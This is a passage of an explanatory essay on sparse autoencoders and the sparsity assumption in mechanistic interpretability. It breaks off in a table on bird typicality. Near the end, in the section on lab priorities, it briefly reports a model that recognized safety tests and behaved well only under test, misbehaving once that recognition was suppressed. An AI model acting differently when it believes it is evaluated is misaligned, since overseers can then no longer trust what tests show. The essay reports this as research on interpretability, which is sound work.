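# Is Sparsity the Right Prior for Human-Understandable Structure in Model Internals?

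## What the sparsity assumption says and why it was adopted

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and each layer of the model rewrites that list. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. It can contain thousands of numbers, and most of them mean nothing to a person when read individually. Researchers therefore want to rewrite an activation as pieces that someone could name, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "this sentence mentions the Golden Gate Bridge".

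Much of the work since 2023 relies on the sparsity assumption, which says that a model represents each input with a few active concepts out of a very large stock, so almost every concept is inactive almost all the time. The assumption has a long history in neuroscience and statistics, and it is convenient because a person can read a short list of concepts. But researchers build it into their tools before applying them to any data, and some of those tools will return a short list regardless of what the model is doing.

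### Features, directions and superposition

A *feature* is a property that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. They roughly mean a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron of its own. Their examples range from curves in a picture to a famous person in a text.

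The *linear representation hypothesis* is a claim about how a network stores features. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each multiplied by its strength:

$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty were separate directions. The hypothesis covers only how a network stores information. Working out that a text is sarcastic may take a great deal of nonlinear computation, but the network then stores the result by adding a vector.

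*Superposition* is the claim that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. If every direction had to be perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 512 dimensions could hold at most 512 features. Overlap causes interference between features. For example, five features in a two-dimensional layer could have directions spaced evenly around a circle, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, but a reading along either neighbour's direction gives 0.31, even though the neighbours are absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes this false signal, but also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active together, its false reading is 0.62 and the subtraction no longer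 clears it, so the scheme works only if features are rarely active at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They generated artificial inputs with 20 features, each equal to zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress these inputs into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them, weighting errors on some features more heavily than others. When every feature was always present, the network kept the 5 most heavily weighted features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them by using overlapping directions, at first in pairs that pointed opposite ways.

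In this result, sparsity is the condition that makes superposition beneficial. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a similar but more general limit. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly as the square of the number of features active at once.

The toy experiment by Elhage and colleagues can't show that real features are sparse, because it produced superposition from data that was already sparse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the experiment's assumptions that real-world concepts occur sparsely, that they far outnumber neurons, and that they differ in importance. Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks, and some studies of individual neurons have since challenged the superposition account.

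### Why a decomposition needs a prior

Even if the linear representation hypothesis holds, a researcher who has only the activations must still find the feature directions, and many sets of directions will reconstruct the same activations equally well.

The difficulty arises even with two features. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the model uses the horizontal axis for one feature and the vertical axis for the other. On each input exactly one feature is active, at +1 or −1, and the four cases are equally common. The activations are then (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both the true axes and axes turned by 45 degrees describe these points perfectly, but the turned axes need two nonzero numbers for each point instead of one. For example, (1, 0) becomes (0.71, −0.71).

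Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding structure in such data, finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Here the variance is one half in every direction, so the method can't distinguish the true axes from any other perpendicular pair. Counting nonzero numbers does distinguish them, and so does adding up absolute values, which gives 1 on the true axes and 1.41 on the turned ones. Adding up squares does not, because the total stays at 1 when the axes are turned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains the general point through symmetry: a dense code can often rotate without losing accuracy, and sparsity removes much of that freedom.

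The same rule can pick the wrong axes. If both features are active on every input, each at +1 or −1, the points lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1) and so on. Each point then takes two nonzero numbers to describe on the true axes, but only one on the turned axes, which run along the square's diagonals. A researcher who prefers sparse descriptions will therefore wrongly choose the turned axes. In both cases, the data fit either pair of axes equally well, so the choice comes from the *prior*, the method's built-in assumption about what structure is likely.

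### From Barlow to a Bayesian prior

The preference for few active units began as a hypothesis about brains. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Olshausen and Field turned this idea into an algorithm in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They conjectured that any natural image can be built from "a small number of descriptors out of a large set". Interpretability researchers now use almost exactly this sparsity assumption.

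Olshausen and Field's algorithm rebuilds an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns. It minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt image plus a penalty on the weights, which is higher when many patterns contribute to the image than when a few do. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the patterns came out as small, localized edges at various angles and scales, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Principal component analysis on natural images does not produce such patterns. The algorithm was also tested on artificial images built from known sparse components, and it recovered those components, even overlapping ones.

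That was an impressive success for the prior, but the data were photographs and the results were judged by comparison with a mammal's neurons. Olshausen and Field wanted a code whose weights were as statistically independent as possible, and whether a person could name the pieces was not one of their criteria.

Later in 1996 Olshausen, in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, set out the probabilistic reading of the cost. Assume that an input $x$ arises as a sum of dictionary directions $D$ with coefficients $a$, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Assume also that each coefficient comes, independently of the others, from a distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta S(a_i)}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the input given the coefficients by the prior probability of the coefficients. Take the negative logarithm, multiply through by $2\sigma^2$, drop the constants, and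 the most probable coefficients are the ones that minimize

$$\|x - Da\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta.$$

The penalty is the prior in logarithmic form. *Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* (2010) explains that when $S$ is the absolute value, the sum is the *L1 norm* and the prior is a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails than a bell curve, so a coefficient is usually negligible but occasionally large. When $S$ is the square, the prior is a bell curve and the penalty is again a sum of squares, which is the same for every pair of perpendicular axes.

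In this form, the assumption is that coefficients are independent as well as sparse, so the presence of one concept gives no information about any other. This fits badly with concepts like dog and animal, since every dog is an animal.

*Representation Learning* (2012) warns that the Bayesian reading of the L1 penalty, as a Laplace prior, is only one of the interpretations that fit the same training criterion. Samples from a Laplace distribution are also almost never exactly zero. The method produces zeros because it reports the single most probable set of coefficients. It is probably safest to treat the prior as a precise statement of what the penalty favours, not as anyone's considered belief about how often concepts occur.

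### The sparse autoencoder

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined the case in which the dictionary has more elements than the input has dimensions. Superposition poses the same problem for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition benefits a network only if its features are sparse. So if a network does use superposition, searching for directions whose sparse combinations reconstruct the activations may recover its features.

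The tool for the search is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to copy activations through a sparse intermediate code. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. An SAE has two parts. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU). The decoder multiplies the resulting code $f$ by a second matrix to rebuild the activation:

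$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is a *latent*, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that latent contributes. The columns together are the *dictionary*. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1,$$

which is the 1996 cost again, with activations in place of images. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. A latent may or may not match a feature of the model. Nothing in the loss checks.

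Stronger algorithms for this problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs for two reasons. First, SAEs scale easily to billions of examples. Second, a very powerful method might find structure that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder does about as much computation as one of the model's layers.

Researchers care about the *L0*, the number of latents active on one token. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute because minimizing the L0 directly is NP-hard, as *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) notes, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. But the L1 penalty depends on the size of a latent as well as its presence. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a simple example in which one latent should have the value 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the latent's value is $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f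 = 1/2$, so the SAE gives the latent half its true strength even though $f = 1$ would reconstruct the input perfectly. An SAE can also lower the penalty without changing its output by shrinking the latents and enlarging the decoder's columns to match. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the columns.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the L0 in advance and removes the shrinkage. Gao and colleagues used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Taken literally, the rule has the odd implication that a comma and a rare technical term each involve exactly $k$ concepts.

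Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave every latent its own threshold instead. Under their JumpReLU rule, a value above the threshold passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. The loss adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its strength. The number of active latents changes in jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly. They estimate the slope of that average from the values close to the threshold. Training settles on thresholds at which a latent that barely fires reduces the error by about $\lambda$. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs were at least as accurate as TopK SAEs at the same L0, and randomly chosen latents of the two kinds were about equally interpretable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*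 (2026) still uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty.

The differences between the three rules matter to engineers. All of them build in the same preference for few active latents per token.

### Four things "sparse" can mean

Sparsity can mean that few features are active on each input, which is what L0 measures, or that each feature is rarely active. People often confuse the two. The average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates, so it depends on the size of the dictionary as well as how often each latent fires. With 4,000 latents that each fire on 1 percent of tokens, an average token has 40 active. With 16 million such latents it has 160,000, which is too many for a short description. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same point about older training methods, which kept each unit's activity low across the dataset without guaranteeing a sparse code for any given input. Conversely, a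 TopK SAE can hold the L0 at 32 while one of its latents fires on every token.

Sparsity can also mean that a network uses few of its connections or mechanisms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rightly treat training for sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention as separate approaches, since one doesn't produce the others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss superposition in the connections, which they regard as a central obstacle to extending an account of one example to the whole model. Gao and colleagues measured a related property they call ablation sparsity, which is whether deleting one latent changes only a few of the model's output scores.

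A sparse code is not necessarily a short explanation. Gao and colleagues made some of their comparisons at an L0 of 128, meaning 128 active latents per token from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Their passages were 64 tokens long, so a reader would face 8,192 active latents per passage. Someone still has to select, group or summarize them. Zhao warns that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand, and that a small, legible one can leave out what matters.

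### Three claims that can fail separately

The case for SAEs depends on three claims: that models represent their inputs sparsely, that a sparsity objective recovers what they represent, and that people understand the resulting features. Evidence for any one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

The claim about networks is hard to separate from the claim about the algorithm. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their largest SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing budget. The missing part may be sparse and the SAE failed to find it, or it may not be sparse at all. Even a perfect reconstruction would not have settled the matter, because an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could assign a latent to every possible activation. As Gao and colleagues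 point out, such an SAE would be maximally sparse and perfectly accurate but would reveal no structure.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates the claims more systematically. He accepts a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store many things as directions. The strong form is that they store everything that way. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Together, the strong form and monosemanticity give the *strong feature hypothesis*, that a large enough catalogue of understandable features would completely describe the model. Smith thinks this is probably false, and the counterexamples challenge different assumptions behind it.

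A network could have a clean direction for a variable that counts the passes through some internal loop, and an SAE could find that direction. Someone who looked at the texts on which the latent fires might still not understand it, because the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the text and makes sense only to a reader who already knows the procedure it belongs to.

Coloured shapes give the opposite result. A model has three features for colour and three for shape, and it represents a red circle as red plus circle. A big enough dictionary can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. A red-circle latent is easy to understand, and it is sparser because one latent is active instead of two. The objective therefore rewards the SAE for replacing the model's six features with nine readable ones that the model doesn't use.

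Smith argues against the strong linear claim with a chess example that draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can follow the rule for knights without storing that rule explicitly anywhere. The knowledge may consist of many small dispositions that together produce legal moves. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero can choose one move over another as the result of a long search, and the reasons may not be recorded anywhere inside it. In such cases, even the best method for finding directions would have nothing to find.

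Experiments support treating sparsity and understandability as separate properties. Before they settled on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models whose own neurons were sparse, even allowing only one active neuron at a time. That rules out superposition, yet the neurons still responded to mixtures of unrelated things. They explain this using a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model has to split its prediction among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss is about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the prediction is always split between two tokens and the loss is about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes features.

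Smith works on SAEs professionally and does not conclude that they are useless. How much of the strong hypothesis a researcher needs depends on the task. Finding one worrying feature in a model requires only that some important things have directions and that a tool can locate them. Certifying a model as safe by listing and checking all its features would require every dangerous capacity to appear in the list, in a form a reviewer could recognize.

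## When a sparsity objective recovers real features

Suppose that a model stores its features as directions and uses only a few of them on each input. An SAE trained on its activations may find those directions, or it may find others that rebuild the activations about as well. Researchers can't check this directly on a language model because they have no list of its true features. They have instead proved theorems about idealized SAEs, trained SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew, and compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. Many of the results look bad for SAEs. A bad result could mean that models aren't sparse, that the training method is poor, or that the score is misleading. So far, most of the bad results seem to come from the methods and the scores.

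### What recovery requires

Recovery is easiest when features sometimes appear alone. If "Arabic text" is the only active feature on some inputs, the activations for those inputs all lie along one ray, and their distance from the origin depends on the feature's strength. A single latent with a dictionary direction along that ray can reconstruct each of them, so a sparsity penalty favours that direction. When many features are active together, the activations fall between the rays and the directions become harder to identify.

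Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give conditions for an idealized SAE. They simplify the training loss by treating features one at a time. Their guarantee for this simplification requires each of $n$ features to be active on at most $1/n$ of inputs, so inputs contain at most one active feature on average. That is far sparser than researchers assume for language models, where SAEs typically use dozens or hundreds of latents per token. The features' directions must also overlap little. When an SAE uses exactly the true directions, its remaining error has an upper bound that grows with the square of the largest overlap.

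Features must also vary separately. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studied the L1 cost without an encoder and asked which dictionaries could not be improved by any small change. Features pass Dorrell's test if switching one off leaves the others free to take their full range of values. Independent sparse features pass, and so do mutually exclusive categories such as mammal and fish, as long as each is absent at least half the time. A feature fails if it appears only when another is present, as "labrador" does with "dog".

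For example, suppose a model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "labrador" adds (0, 1), so a labrador is (1, 1). Suppose also that half the dogs are labradors. With the true directions, the L1 penalty is 1 for an ordinary dog and 2 for a labrador, or 1.5 on average. If the labrador direction is replaced with one that points at (1, 1), the penalty for an ordinary dog is still 1, but the penalty for a labrador drops to 1.41. The average falls to 1.21 with no loss of accuracy. The dictionary with the lower penalty has no latent that fires on all dogs, and a better optimizer would only find that dictionary more reliably.

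This fault in the objective is hardly evidence against sparse representation, since a model that activates "dog" and "labrador" together is still using two features out of thousands. The fault arises because the standard prior assumes that features are independent as well as sparse.

Dorrell also tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On the kind of text used for training, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 frequently active latents violated the condition. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. So the SAE had learned something close to what the objective favours for its training text. That doesn't make its latents true features, since a dictionary that splits dogs into labradors and other dogs would also pass. A dictionary can even pass with features missing, because a feature that varies widely while the existing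 latents are off can stay in the reconstruction error without making the solution unstable.

### How training gets stuck

Training can also fail to find the true features even when they would give the lowest possible loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never appear together. An SAE with two latents could assign one to each feature and reconstruct both perfectly. Suppose instead that the first latent fires with strength 1 for both features and the second never fires. The best direction for the first latent is then the average, (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 for each feature. Neither a change to the decoder alone nor a small change to the encoder alone reduces this error. The second latent receives no training signal because it never fires.

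Such a trap is called a *spurious partial minimum*. Tang and colleagues prove that one exists for every way of sorting features into groups that share a latent, provided that some encoder can produce the grouping. The theorem does not establish how often training falls into these traps, but resampling, a common technique in which engineers restart latents that never fire, provides some evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, an SAE trained with resampling ended with a lower loss than one trained without it, so ordinary training had probably got stuck.

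An SAE with almost no reconstruction error may still have the wrong dictionary. If there are more latents than features, the equations for perfect reconstruction have many solutions, and some contain none of the true directions. Tang and colleagues show an SAE that reached nearly zero error on four known features, although its directions matched none of them. Their general result covers losses without an explicit sparsity penalty, and a penalty would exclude some of these solutions. They propose tying a few latents to directions that researchers already know, which gives the SAE information that sparsity doesn't supply. On artificial data, this modestly raised the share of the remaining features that a TopK SAE recovered, from 84.9 to 87.6 percent.

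### Tests with known features

The most discouraging results come from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values, which never happens with a real model. They tested TopK, JumpReLU and two newer types, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once.

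In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, where 100 percent would be perfect reconstruction. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features. The other three each recovered 7 to 9 percent, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67 percent of the variance.

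These results can't be evidence against sparsity as a description of models, because the data were sparse by construction. TopK's near-perfect score also shows that the equally common features could be recovered. The other three training rules were at fault, and explained variance was a poor measure of success.

The test is also severe because it packs 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, positive or negative (1 means they are identical and 0 that they are perpendicular). Twenty active features of strength 1 therefore produce false readings of about 0.45 along the direction of an absent feature. About 40 absent features would give a reading above 1, which is twice the number actually present. Tang and colleagues ran a less crowded test, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and about 10 active at a time.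 BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered about 84 percent of the features, even though a match required a cosine similarity above 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none by that standard. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the size of the dictionary, but crowding seems to explain much of the difference in results. Nobody knows how crowded the activations of a real language model are.

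### Random baselines

Without a list of true features, researchers judge SAEs on real models by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by making parts of the SAE random. They trained ordinary SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary keeps its random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
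- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random direction, and training can adjust only its threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a label, such as the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, a successful edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer for the language Parisians speak is still French. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

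| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In an automated test of interpretability, one language model described a latent from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. Predictions were right 90 percent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 percent for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, predictions were more than 70 percent accurate for only about 30 percent of latents.

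Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, which slightly overstates how well the baselines do. Only the soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on every score in the table, and the other two explain much less variance. Across all their comparisons, the trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variance in 30 of 30 cases, at sparse probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that start, and in 2,304 dimensions almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a random direction. But when they raised the required similarity to the start from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to such a feature from 0.6 to about 0.3, the decoder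 still scored 0.68 on causal editing.

The criticism of the scores is therefore sound. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will predict a given label by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated a feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. But they also suggest that TopK's success on artificial data is an artifact, because frozen versions of TopK also score well on Gemma. That doesn't follow, because scores that can't detect true features aren't evidence that TopK misses them.

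Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained SAEs on the open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing from text, but SAEs trained on their activations had latents about as interpretable as those from the real models, and most other quality scores were similar too. In a control experiment that gave every token fresh random noise each time it appeared, the scores were much further from those of the real models.

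A likely explanation is that text is already sparse before the model processes it. Any given word is absent from most positions, and a random layer mostly preserves this sparsity. If the input is $Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has new directions but the same sparse code. An SAE can then find real structure that comes from the text rather than from training. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks also add some sparsity.

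Trained and random models did differ clearly in one way. In trained models, latents in later layers fire on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models latents fire on only one or a few tokens at every depth. So the usual scores don't measure something important that training adds. The result weakens the argument that a high-scoring SAE reveals sparse concepts the model has learned, though it does not suggest that trained models are dense.

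### Choosing the wrong L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE's L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference, with a lower value giving shorter but less accurate descriptions.

Their simplest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One feature tends to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they set the L0 to 1.8 and started from the correct solution, training moved the SAE away from it, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the co-occurring feature.

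The mixing reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose feature B accompanies feature A 80 percent of the time, both have strength 1, and the SAE has only one latent for the pair. A latent that points purely along A misses B, for an average squared error of 0.8. Adding 0.8 of B to its direction cuts the error to 0.16, but the reconstruction then includes some B even when A appears alone. When two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent that contains a negative component of Harry Potter. They regard both kinds of mixing as a form of *feature hedging*, in which an SAE blends correlated features because it lacks the capacity to represent them separately. Earlier work had found hedging in SAEs with too few latents in total.

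An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, probably because the SAE can spread one feature over several latents without penalty, which restores the rotational freedom that sparsity was supposed to remove. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, while an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent.

This undermines the standard way to compare SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction accuracy against L0 and prefer whichever type is more accurate at the same L0. The comparison of JumpReLU and TopK described earlier relied on this method. At an L0 of 5 in the larger test, a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with its mixed-up latents had an error of 2.73, so a researcher using this method would reject the correct dictionary.

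To estimate the right L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare activations with every direction in the dictionary. If each latent tracks one feature, most directions should barely overlap with a given activation. If latents mix features, there will be many spurious matches. On artificial data, spurious matches were lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents, they rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing also worked best at about that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

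The figure of 200 is rough. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a long range, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The artificial tests were also easy in one respect, because they had fewer features than dimensions and so no superposition. In harder conditions, matching the L0 is evidently not enough. Korznikov and colleagues matched it exactly, and most of their SAEs still failed.

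These results are mixed evidence for the sparsity prior. Two hundred active latents out of 32,768 is 0.6 percent, which is still sparse by any ordinary standard. But the results are evidence against assuming that a sparser description is better. If a token involves about 200 features, a list of 30 is easier to read because it represents them inaccurately.

### What each encoder assumes

An SAE's encoder adds its own assumptions, which *Projecting Assumptions* derives from the shape of the region where a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that a flat boundary separates from everything else. Under TopK, whether a latent fires depends on how active the others are, which makes the firing regions more flexible. TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but it uses the same number of latents for every input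 and so assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

The first of two simple experiments used clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and others further out, with each cluster representing a concept. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but a line drawn to capture an inner cluster tends to capture outer ones too. The experiment measured F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't.

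The second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters.

*Projecting Assumptions* also introduces an alternative, SpaDE, which activates latents according to an activation's distance from a set of learned landmarks. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. It also had the most class-specific latents on activations from DINOv2, an image model, for photographs from ten classes. But SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and the experiments mostly tested concepts that exclude one another. These conditions suit photographs sorted into classes better than text, where a single token can be French, sarcastic and part of a recipe. SpaDE's results show that an encoder does well when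 its assumptions fit the data, but not which assumptions fit a language model.

The clusters show that the sparsity assumption is ambiguous, because it could refer to few active concepts or few active latents. If a concept takes up 62 dimensions, an SAE may need about 62 latents to describe it, even if it's the only concept present and almost never appears. The days of the week raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since some models arrange them in a circle, which needs two dimensions. A model that uses very few concepts at a time is sparse in the sense that matters to a reader, but it could still need many active latents, and an SAE with a low L0 would then describe it badly.

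### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two leading groups have since moved away from trying to decompose whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of specific safety problems with measurable results. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but it couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low the error needed to be. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on removing knowledge from models were also poor.

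Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had long been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a growing number of incidents of misbehaviour to investigate.

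These decisions are weak evidence about sparsity. A team might abandon full decomposition because models aren't sparse, because they are sparse but current SAEs can't find the features, or because the work would take ten years and the safety problems need solving sooner. Lindsey's reasons are mostly of the last kind, and would apply even if SAEs worked well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variety.

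The DeepMind decision is somewhat more informative, because disappointing experiments contributed to it. But those experiments tested particular SAEs on particular tasks, and the team says it can't rule out success for more ambitious approaches given time and investment. One of the team's main examples of useful interpretability is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognizing safety tests and behaved perfectly in them. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. This method required one meaningful direction in the model, and could have worked whether or not the rest of the activation was sparse.

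## How human concepts are structured in mind and brain

Even if an SAE recovered every feature of a model, people could use the result only if the features resembled concepts they have or could learn. Sparsity has some intuitive appeal because people usually describe a thing by naming a few of its properties. Psychologists have tested how people organize concepts since the 1970s, and neuroscientists have recorded cells that respond to particular people and places. Parts of this research fit the sparsity assumption well. But some everyday categories have no property that all their members share, which is a problem for a tool that looks for one latent per concept.

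### From definitions to typicality

The classical view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, is that a concept is a definition. For example, a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides. A figure must meet all of these conditions to be a triangle, and there are no degrees of membership. In early laboratory experiments, researchers assumed this view and asked people to discover rules such as "all red triangles". A single on-off unit could represent such a concept.

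The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things an everyday word covers often share no common feature. Games, for example, are linked only by overlapping similarities, like those within a family. People also treat some members of a category as better examples than others. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch reports in *Principles of Categorization* that people agree closely on how typical each member is, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. They are quicker to confirm that typical members belong, and they tend to name them first when listing examples. English also reflects the difference, since it sounds natural to call a penguin "technically a bird" but odd to say that of a robin.

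Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, ran six experiments to find out where typicality comes from. In the first, 400 students listed the attributes of 120 items, 20 from each of six broad categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Each attribute received a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. Here is the calculation for five birds, with four made-up attributes each:

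| Bird | Attributes, with the number of these birds that have each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | feathers (5), flies (4), perches in trees (3), sings (2) | 14 |
| Sparrow | feathers (5), flies (4), perches in trees (3), sings (2) | 14 |
| Owl | feathers (5), flies (4), perches in trees (3), hunts at night (1) | 13 |
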